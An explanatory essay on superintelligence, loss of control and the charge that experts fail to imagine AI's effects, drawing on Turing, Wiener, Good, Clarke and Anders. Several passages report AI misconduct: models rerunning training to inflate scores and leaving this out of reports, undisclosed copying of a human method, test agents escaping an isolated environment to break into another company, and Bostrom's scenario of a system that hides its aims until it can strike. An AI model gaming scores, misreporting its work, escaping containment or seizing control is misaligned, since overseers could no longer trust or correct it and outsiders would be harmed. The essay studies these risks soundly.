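# Controlling superintelligent AI: the debate over whether experts fail to imagine its effects

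## What superintelligence and loss of control mean

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Some AI researchers believe that their colleagues and the public underestimate what such a system would do to society, and conclude that keeping it under human control should be a main goal of AI research. Others reply that this fear rests more on imagination than on evidence. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had each stated a version of the fear by 1965, when chess programs played at the level of a decent amateur.

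### The basic terms

The phrase "virtually all domains" matters in Bostrom's definition because computers have long outperformed people in single domains, such as arithmetic and chess. A superintelligent system would, for instance, run a cancer laboratory better than any biologist and draft a treaty better than any diplomat. Bostrom describes three forms it could take: a mind that works like a human one but much faster, a large collective of minds that together outperform any person, and a mind whose thinking is of higher quality than a human's.

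The computer scientist Yorick Wilks questioned this scheme in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), a Gresham College lecture. He observed that very fast calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent. He also saw no reason to accept Bostrom's claim that any one of the three forms could in time develop the other two, since gains in processor speed had not by themselves made AI programs better. These objections do little to weaken the definition, which concerns results and need not specify how a system achieves them. But anyone who predicts that faster machines will become wiser needs to give an argument for it.

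Human-level AI, which many sources call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly every cognitive task about as well as a skilled person. Such a program could take over an accountant's job one month and a translator's the next, so a program that can only translate doesn't qualify, however well it translates.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI does the work of improving AI. Suppose that a system takes a month to find a better way of training AI, and that the successor it trains finds the next improvement in a week. Bostrom wrote the pace of such a process as

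dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, O the "optimization power" (the skilled effort that goes into improving it) and R the "recalcitrance" (how hard further improvement is). While people supply the effort, O does not depend on I. Once the system supplies it, O grows with I. If R then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially; if R rises in proportion to I, growth is merely steady. Wilks dismissed the equation as decorative and suspected that Ohm's law had inspired it. It certainly yields no forecast, because nobody knows how to measure O or R. It does show where people disagree, which is over whether improving AI gets harder faster than AI gets better at the job.

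Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good for people. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass and the assistant deletes the test, the assistant is misaligned in a small way. Control is people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system (some researchers also use the word more narrowly, to mean getting safe work out of models they do not trust). A bank that can halt its trading program at any moment has control of it, even if the program trades badly. People can therefore control a misaligned system if they notice what it is doing and can step in soon enough. They could also, in principle, lose control of an aligned system without coming to harm.

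Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that shape important outcomes. For example, a country would have lost control if its power grid ran on an AI system that its engineers could not retrain or switch off. Official definitions vary. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, with control expensive or impossible to regain. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess, covers a different range of outcomes. The difference matters because a loose definition makes false alarms over minor incidents more likely and makes it hard to agree on what would count as an early warning sign.

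An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second kind includes a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived. A war that killed millions would not be an existential catastrophe if civilization recovered. The definitions do not make loss of control over AI an existential catastrophe, though it might lead to one.

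### Turing, Wiener and Good

*Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May of that year, starts from the universality of digital computers, meaning that a computer with the right program can imitate any machine that takes in data and prints out results. If the brain is such a machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing acknowledged that this argument assumes the brain's behavior can be predicted by calculation, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied on quantum-mechanical grounds. He also acknowledged that the computer would need perhaps a hundred times the storage of the Manchester machine, then among the most advanced, and that no one knew how to write the program.

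Near the end of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing discussed why people dislike the idea of thinking machines. "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do," he said, and asked where that would leave humanity. Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to pigs or rats overtaking humans, which troubles nobody because it would take millions of years. He called the danger from machines "remote but not astronomically remote", since if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

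Turing went further in another radio talk of about the same date, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on a BBC discussion program in Manchester. He assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. They would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, credits this passage with the idea that machines might take over soon after becoming intelligent. Turing did not explain why the machines would want control or how they would get it.

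Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was concerned less with superior minds than with programs that already existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he described a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that it had therefore escaped its programmer's complete control, although the programmer was far more intelligent in every other respect.

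Wiener argued that people steer a machine by seeing what is happening and correcting it. A machine that acts much faster than they do may finish before they understand what it is doing, so their criticism, though possible in theory, comes too late to matter. An off switch does not solve this, because an operator may have the power to stop the machine but lack the information that it is time to do so. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up without signals about where the limbs are.

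The results of using such a machine depend on its instructions. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing a war game might win on points at the cost of national survival, if the game's rules left survival out. Wiener concluded that people had better check beforehand that the goal they give such a machine is the one they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". Researchers now call this the alignment problem. It can arise without superintelligence, although Wiener thought that greater intelligence would make it worse. People want a slave to be both clever and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

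The best-known of the early arguments comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in a few sentences, which come apart into these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
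4. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are close to true by definition. The fourth is a prediction, and it also assumes that someone lets the machines do the designing and that each improvement leaves the next one within reach. Good (1962) had addressed both doubts in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He allowed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, but answered that it could enlarge itself instead. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case computers would translate languages and write music at great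 speed but without much inspiration. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, but offered no proof. He guessed in the earlier essay that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in the later one he thought it more likely than not that it would arrive before 2000. He was wrong about the timing, but this doesn't affect the steps of his argument, which is about what would happen once an ultraintelligent machine exists.

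Good gave no reason to expect the condition in the last step to hold. Still, his 1965 essay opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He put the machine's value at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes was supposedly worth to the world, but was unsure whether that value was positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later complained in *Technological Singularity* that Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing consequence. In Vinge's view, such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

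### Sudden and gradual loss of control

In a sudden loss of control, an AI system resists correction and humans fail to stop it. Bostrom imagines a system that cooperates while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" when it is strong enough. The argument for takeover depends mainly on whether a system would acquire goals that led it to do this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes the newer, gradual scenarios, notes that most of the older literature on AI and existential risk describes a sudden loss of control.

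People can lose control gradually even if no AI system resists them. They hand over decisions one after another, often for sensible reasons, until they cannot take them back. For example, a welfare ministry might let an AI system decide claims, then retire the staff who knew the rules and build its budget around the savings. The minister could still order a shutdown, but payments to millions of people would stop the same day.

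*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this to a whole society. In its scenario, AI outcompetes people in labor and decision-making, and even in art and companionship, so firms replace their staff. The firms grow richer and use their wealth to push governments and public opinion towards more replacement. A state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens and has less reason to heed them, while AI gives it new ways to influence what they think. Each round of replacement leaves people less able to resist the next. AI systems need not conspire for this to happen, and aligning each one with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop it. In a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, many AI-driven disruptions weaken economic and political institutions until society can no longer absorb a shock and collapses.

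Governments and companies have taken back powers they once delegated. The gradual account therefore depends on its claim that a firm or country that kept people in charge would fall too far behind its competitors to continue doing so. How far behind it fell would depend on the size of AI's advantage over human workers, which may differ considerably between fields such as logistics and criminal justice. Wiener's bottle factory doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because the machinery does not resist and the owner never decides to give up authority but discovers the problem too late.

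### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest public AI models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. No public model yet does nearly every cognitive task as well as a skilled person, so full human-level AI and superintelligence are both still hypothetical. The evidence on an intelligence explosion is disputed. The evaluation group METR reported on November 5 that models inside the AI company Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as in late 2025, mostly because AI agents were helping with the research, but the computer scientist Ramez Naam replied that the published material was not detailed enough to verify this. The International AI Safety Report concluded in February, according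 to Computer Weekly, that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control and that there was too little evidence to determine when they might be able to. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated software environment reached the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI realized only afterwards what they had done.

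## What counts as a failure of imagination

To accuse experts of a failure of imagination is to say that they are wrong about the future because they could not or would not picture it. The phrase became common after 2004, when the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 wrote that the most important failure was "one of imagination". In everyday use it covers several different mistakes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

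### Clarke's two kinds of failed prophecy

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave the phrase a narrower meaning in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He collected cases of competent scientists wrongly declaring something impossible, and sorted them into failures of nerve and failures of imagination.

In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see the conclusion they lead to. Clarke's best-known example is the American astronomer Simon Newcomb. Shortly before the Wright brothers flew, Newcomb wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Yet the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print, and the Wrights were mounting a gasoline engine on wings. Clarke observed that Newcomb did not lack imagination, since he allowed that some wholly new discovery, such as a way to neutralize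 gravity, might make flight practical. Newcomb likewise begins his essay *Is the Airship Coming?* by making the answer depend on future scientific discoveries.

A failure of imagination, as Clarke defined it, happens when the forecaster has assembled the available facts correctly, but the decisive facts "are still undiscovered" and the forecaster does not admit that they might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers could learn the shapes, distances and motions of stars and planets but never their chemical composition. He was right about the instruments of 1835, but the spectroscope later made it possible to identify the elements in a star by spreading its light into colors. Comte's mistake was to say "never". Clarke did not blame him for failing to imagine the spectroscope, because nobody could have.

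The two classes are harder to apply than they seem, even for Clarke, who invented them. In one chapter he explained that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics, and in the next he wrote that Newcomb "simply lacked the courage" to face the facts. These are different faults, and a critic who switches from one to the other is guessing at what someone was thinking. Pessimism does not prove either fault. Wilbur Wright admitted in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, yet he neither lacked nerve nor misunderstood aerodynamics.

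Clarke's collection also leaves out every denial that turned out to be correct, although he dismissed perpetual motion as a wild dream. He nevertheless drew a law from the collection, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". Nobody can estimate that probability from a list of failures alone. Counting only successful predictions similarly makes forecasters look better than they are. *The perils of spaceflight prediction*, an article in The Space Review, observes that people whose unlikely predictions come true acquire a reputation as seers.

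If Clarke's terms are used strictly, much of the dispute about superintelligence concerns failures of nerve rather than failures of imagination. Some researchers may accept that superintelligence is coming but expect society to carry on much as before. If the critics are right, these researchers are refusing a conclusion that follows from what they already accept, which is roughly what Vinge accused Good of doing. A failure of imagination would be to claim that no future discovery could ever make superintelligence possible.

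### Anders and the Promethean gap

The philosopher Günther Anders was troubled by people who knew the facts, accepted the conclusion and remained unmoved. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), published in English in 2025 as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, he described a widening distance between people and the things they make, which he called the *prometheisches Gefälle*, or Promethean gap. People can make a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture its consequences, and they can kill hundreds of thousands but cannot mourn them. In a later essay, *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders gave rough numbers for this gap: a person can repent of one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but has no difficulty killing a hundred thousand people.

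One of his examples is an American bomber pilot who helped destroy cities during the war without thinking much about it. Afterwards the pilot tried to grasp what he had done but could not, and more information would not have helped him. He withdrew to a monastery, and a year later newspapers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it."

Anders wrote that the people in charge of the bomb were incompetent to judge it, but that this was "certainly not their fault", because human imagination and feeling have limits that human production does not. He concluded that no group of experts could claim special competence over the possible end of the world. He also thought people could stretch their imaginations through effort and needed the courage to be afraid. His charge is therefore very different from Clarke's, which experts can answer by getting their facts and inferences right.

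The historian Jason Dawsey, in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (2026), asks from a Marxist standpoint what role capital, competition and class still play if the failure of imagination lies in human nature. The question matters for AI because a company director may picture a catastrophe clearly and still continue so that a competitor doesn't build superintelligent AI first, and a more vivid imagination would not change that decision.

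The idea is also difficult to apply to superintelligence. Anders was writing about weapons that governments had already tested, and he complained that people could not imagine what they had made. Critics say AI researchers cannot imagine something that nobody has made yet, so the researchers may be unmoved because they doubt it is coming.

The philosopher Sasha Mudd applies the gap to AI in her September 2026 essay *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, a response to a *New York Times* editorial which argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". Mudd thinks the hard part comes before that decision, when a society must recognize that a promising technology is dangerous enough to restrain. People can picture the mushroom clouds of a nuclear war or the morgues of a pandemic, but they encounter loss of control over superintelligence as probabilities and chains of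 events that no one has lived through, so they can discuss human extinction while picturing almost nothing.

Mudd then qualifies her own diagnosis. The people building AI imagine its benefits in detail, such as cured diseases, uploaded minds and settlements beyond Earth. So the problem may be a clash between "two quite incompatible ways of imagining the end". In one, the upheaval leads to something better and the main danger is moving too slowly, while in the other it is a disaster that people can barely comprehend. If she is right, telling AI developers to use more imagination won't help.

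Mudd's examples are a few famous men, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and they do not tell us how most AI researchers think. Loss of control also has some familiar images. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski remarked in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, that the computer that takes over the world is a staple of science fiction. Gradual loss of control fits Mudd's description better, because it is hard to make a good film about officials slowly forgetting how to do their ministry's work.

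### Four meanings of the charge

Clarke and Anders together describe three mistakes. A fourth possibility is that the person lacked evidence, which isn't necessarily a mistake. The examples below are invented.

| What is missing | Example | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for unknown facts | A researcher says that superintelligence can never exist, because no known training method would produce it. | Saying "not by any known method" instead of "never" |
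| Acceptance of known implications | A minister expects AI to outperform every civil servant within five years and approves a thirty-year hiring plan. | Following the premises through |
| Evidence | An economist forecasts slow change without having seen the results that AI companies keep secret. | Publication of the results |
| Feeling | An engineer puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent and gives it less thought than a pension. | Anders's exercise of the moral imagination, if it works |

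Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech on September 11, 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had a sound reason to think so, because physicists at the time split nuclei by firing particles at them, but nearly all the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of a way around the problem. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, one neutron would become two, then four, then eight. After 80 rounds there would be 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. No one knew of an element that behaved like this until the discovery of uranium fission more than five years later.

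Rutherford's "moonshine" remark therefore fits Clarke's definition of a failure of imagination. Clarke used Rutherford as an example because Rutherford had not allowed for a reaction that would release more energy than it took to start. But the remark was correct about the methods known in 1933. If no element had behaved as Szilard hoped, historians would now cite it as an example of good sense.

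The case of Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, is less clear. The physicist Michael Nielsen recalls in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb project was a great folly. "The bomb will never go off," Leahy said, citing his expertise in explosives. Nielsen concludes that sudden technical advances can shock even top experts, and that institutions may not have time to adapt to superintelligence.

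The key facts were already known when Leahy made his prediction, since physicists had run a chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. The anecdote doesn't show how much nuclear physics he had learned, so it's unclear whether he refused to accept a known implication. He may instead have applied his knowledge of ordinary explosives to a device that worked on a different principle. Some doubt was reasonable before the first test. In a Los Alamos betting pool on the size of the explosion, the physicist Norman Ramsey bet on zero. But Leahy, like Comte, had no good grounds for saying "never".

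The nuclear-powered bomber is a case in which the doubters were right. From 1946 the United States tried to build a reactor-powered aircraft that could stay in the air far longer than any other plane. The idea broke no law of physics, and engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat in ground tests. But the shielding the crew needed was very heavy, and long-range missiles made the aircraft less necessary. President Kennedy canceled the program in 1961, after 15 years and about a billion dollars. An official who dismissed the project in 1950 could easily have been accused of lacking imagination.

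The bomber also tests Clarke's claim, made a year later, that anything theoretically possible will be achieved "if it is desired greatly enough". If the claim can be defended by saying that nobody wanted the aircraft enough, no canceled project could ever count against it. Clarke's own foresight was mixed. According to *Don't say you weren't warned*, a post on the blog Rough Type, he expected an "orbital post office" to make airmail obsolete in the quite near future. Email did replace most letters, but decades later, and it travels mainly through cables.

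### The charge in the debate about AI

Few writers on AI use the exact phrase "failure of imagination". *Fear of AI is nothing new*, a blog post that draws on Anders, comes close when it mentions an apparent "failure of the popular imagination" about AI's future effects. It borrows Anders's idea that modern people are inverted utopians because they cannot imagine what they have created, the reverse of the old utopians' problem. The charge can also be made against pessimists. The post quotes a software writer who worries that people miss benefits, such as a thousand small improvements to their lives, when all they see is robots taking over existing work.

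Many more people make the same accusation in other words, such as "complacency", "denial" or "underestimation". In *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026), the South African AI researcher Benjamin Rosman writes that governments are dangerously underestimating how quickly AI could automate cognitive work. In *The Problem* (2025), which sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues write that the pace of AI has caught governments and voters "flat-footed". In *Cyber attacks?* (September 2026), Blanchette and Vaast call for "anticipatory thinking" in testing and governing AI.

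These accusations differ. Rosman's is about speed, so one can check it over the next few years by comparing governments' plans with AI's actual effect on office work. He also asks South Africa to stress-test its economic policies, which makes sense even for a government that doubts his timetable. Bensinger and colleagues make a larger claim, and a government could recognize how fast AI is advancing and still reject their conclusion about extinction.

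The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, regards the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. On this view, people have imagined too much rather than too little, encouraged by companies with products to sell.

### Why the charge cannot show that anyone is wrong

Experts will dismiss a danger if it is not real, but also if it is real and they cannot imagine it. No one can tell from the dismissal alone whether the danger is real. A critic who infers the danger from the experts' lack of imagination has already assumed that it is real, which is what the critic needed to prove. A failure of imagination can explain the experts' error once someone has shown that they made one.

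A small calculation makes the limit precise. Suppose that a danger is as likely as not to be real. Suppose also that experts are rather unimaginative, so that they would dismiss it 60 percent of the time if it were real and 95 percent of the time if it were not. On learning that they dismiss it, one should revise the probability that it is real from 50 percent to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 39 percent.

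If the experts were even less imaginative, the result would move closer to 50 percent, the point at which their opinion is worthless as evidence. It would rise above 50 percent only if they dismissed real dangers more readily than unreal ones, which a lack of imagination alone would not make them do. A lack of imagination can therefore be a reason to ignore the experts, but not to believe the opposite of what they say.

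The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that there is no basis for saying AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030. She said nobody can specify the operations by which machines would build machines smarter than us, since anyone who could would have built them already. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that if forecasting an invention required knowing how to build it, nobody could ever forecast one. He quoted Nassim Nicholas Taleb's remark that a Stone Age forecaster who could describe the wheel would already know how to build one.

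Häggström is right that the lack of a blueprint does not make the forecast baseless. It can rest on other grounds, such as the recent rate of progress, but he does not supply them in his reply. Hattiangadi has not committed Clarke's failure of imagination, because she doubts the predicted date and does not say that smarter machines are impossible.

Taleb's wheel example is also a problem for people who predict a particular catastrophe. If nobody can know the content of a future discovery, nobody can cite it as support for that prediction. The discovery could equally make AI easy to control. Allowing for unknown facts should make a forecaster less certain in general, but not by itself more pessimistic.

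### When the charge is fair

The cases above suggest five conditions.

1. The critic points to a definite statement and says what is wrong with it. "The bomb will never go off" qualifies, but a relaxed tone does not.

2. The critic shows the error independently, from what happened or from facts that the accused person accepts. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at takeoff to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at roughly one ton. He found nothing wrong with Campbell's mathematics, and refuted him by identifying two bad assumptions, a wasteful flight path and a very low acceleration. Nielsen thinks that disagreement about superintelligence also comes mainly from sincerely held differences in assumptions.

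3. The decisive fact was within reach at the time, or the accused person denied that any such fact could exist. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes a "technological horizon", which takes in the futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and society. Nobody deserves blame for failing to describe what lies beyond it. Lazar asks whether truly transformative AI falls inside the horizon, and the answer matters to optimists and pessimists alike.

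4. The accused person has not already examined the possibility and given a good answer. Before the first atomic test, physicists asked whether the explosion could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the atmosphere. They did the analysis and found a satisfactory margin of safety. As Cegłowski notes, they could trust the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. They rejected a terrifying idea without any failure of imagination. No comparably settled theory exists for superintelligence, so neither side can yet close the question with a calculation.

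5. The critic's own pictures of the future face the same test. An essay from the Social Science Research Council cites a list of more than 200 dates on which somebody predicted an apocalypse. That list no more refutes the next warning than Clarke's list refutes the next skeptic, but anyone who warns of a catastrophe should be able to say what would count against it.

Superintelligence does not exist, so no one can check forecasts against its actual effects. A critic who accuses someone of failing to imagine those effects must therefore start from what that person already believes. An economist who expects AI to do all scientific research within a few years, but still forecasts ordinary growth for the rest of the century, needs to explain how both can be true. If the economist instead doubts that AI will do all that research, the critic needs to offer evidence that it will.

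## The argument that superintelligence would change society more than researchers expect

An economist who expects AI to take over scientific research but still forecasts ordinary growth has to reject some part of the following argument:

1. Human ability is not a ceiling for machines.
2. AI can take over the work of improving AI.
3. Greater cognitive ability brings greater power to change the world.
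4. The change would come faster than institutions can adapt.

If all four premises hold, superintelligence would transform society soon after it arrived, whether or not it had harmful goals. But because the argument depends on all four, small doubts about each add up. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should see only about a 41 percent chance that all four are true.

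The typical AI researcher seems to agree that advanced AI would bring dramatic change, but to doubt that the change would come quickly. In a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80 percent chance that it would within thirty years.

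### Human ability is not a ceiling for machines

Bensinger and colleagues start their case about human extinction from the premise that superintelligence would change society more than researchers expect. They support it partly with the history of automation. When programmers automate a task, computers usually come to do it far better than people and spend little time at the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of human games and surpassed every human player in three days.

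They also argue that humans are very unlikely to be the best possible scientists, because the human brain is limited in speed and size. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Evolution did not shape people to do science, and the width of the birth canal restricted how large their brains could grow, whereas an engineer can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

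The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) thought such arguments rested on a myth. In his *Wired* essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, he listed five assumptions that he found no evidence for and answered each with a claim of his own.

| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than people, and exponentially. | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. |
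| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours. | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AI will not either. |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon. | Cost will limit any imitation of human thinking in another material. |
| Intelligence can grow without limit. | Every dimension of intelligence is finite. |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems. | Intelligence is only one factor in progress. |

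Kelly concludes that nobody can rank minds on a single ladder, since a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns and no person could. This is a good objection to drawing intelligence as a line with ants at one end and Einstein near the other. It does not affect Bostrom's definition, under which a system must beat people in virtually every domain, because that requires no common scale. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", answers a similar objection with a joke about size. Size has no single dimension either, since a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is longer than a person but narrower, yet nobody hesitates to call a jumbo jet bigger than a person.

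Kelly also expects design trade-offs to prevent any one system from doing everything better than people, because a mind that does everything will lose to specialized minds at each task. That is true with fixed energy and hardware, but a data center can use vastly more of both than a brain. Society might also change without such a system. Kelly observes that industrial machines as a class outdo people physically, although no single machine beats an average person at everything, and those machines still transformed society. His point about silicon concerns AI that thinks as people do, but he expects AI to think quite differently, and a system that does so could still outperform people.

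The premise doesn't require infinite intelligence, only a limit well above the human level. Kelly asks what evidence there is that "the limit is not us". The evidence is decisive in chess and Go, and AI's proofs of conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades extend it to at least one science. The AI Futures Project compares Kelly's kind of doubt to clocking the fastest sprinter at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing in the universe can go faster. A reader commented on the post that sporting records improve by ever smaller margins, so the comparison if anything suggests a nearby plateau. But runners plateau because they all have much the same bodies, while AI developers can change nearly everything about their machines.

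Kelly was right in 2017 that no measure showed AI doubling at regular intervals, but at least one now does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, reports METR's finding that the length of the machine-learning tasks AI could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. This measures success at one kind of work, not intelligence. The premise is best supported for such work, where a program can practice against a clear score, but nobody knows how far AI could surpass the best human diplomats.

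### AI can take over the work of improving AI

AI already does much of the work of AI research. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, by the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), collects some of the AI companies' announcements. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", and it aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The startup Weco reported that one of its AI agents spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and that the result beat a version engineers had tuned for two years.

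The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out post-training, the later stage when developers refine a model's skills, on a smaller model, given only a fairly vague instruction. It also reported Anthropic's estimate that people make less than 10 percent of the decisions about the direction of its research. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had already argued in May that AI could automate a major component of AI research. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) relied largely on evidence from coding, where one of Anthropic's models had scored 93.9 percent on a standard benchmark.

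These systems mostly improve AI by trial and error. An agent proposes a change, runs an experiment, and keeps the change if the score goes up. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once imagined a program that would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement, but 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 points out that this is almost impossible in practice, so developers now test changes instead. Progress is therefore fastest where a good test exists, and an agent may learn to raise its score on a poor test without making a real improvement.

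Research also requires new ideas, which can't be scored before someone has them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The existing method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips (GPUs) and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper about the existing method.

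GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance, and their records show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own.

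Epoch AI then tested newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than any other model by partly rebuilding the human method, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after some bad results. None matched the original, so these models still have difficulty carrying out an idea even when they don't need to invent it.

The test measured the models against a single successful invention. Most human ideas in machine learning fail, and a team of doctoral students with the same computing time might also have fallen well short of one of the year's better papers. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The misleading reports may be the more serious problem, because a laboratory that has to check everything its automated researchers report saves less time by using them.

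*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a second experiment with a similar result. The organizers object that most tests of automated research use narrow tasks with easily verified answers, so they gave agents open-ended research questions instead. Expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task.

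The part of research that AI cannot do matters more than one might expect. Suppose that a project takes 100 weeks and that AI makes 90 percent of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 weeks shrink to less than one, but the other ten weeks remain, and the project takes 10.9 weeks. The whole speeds up by

1 / (0.10 + 0.90/100) ≈ 9.2 times.

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI can do 90 percent of the work, even an infinitely fast AI would make the whole process only 10 times faster. Raising that share to 95 percent, without making the AI any faster, would make the process about 17 times faster. A reader raised the objection with Clark, who conceded in the comments of his newsletter, Import AI, that it might be right and that he had little evidence of AI producing the rare insights that change a field. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far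 AI can automate each. This work could eventually replace the hypothetical 90 percent with a measured figure.

The example is limited because a ninefold speed-up would still be enormous, and researchers would surely rearrange their work to rely less on the slow part.

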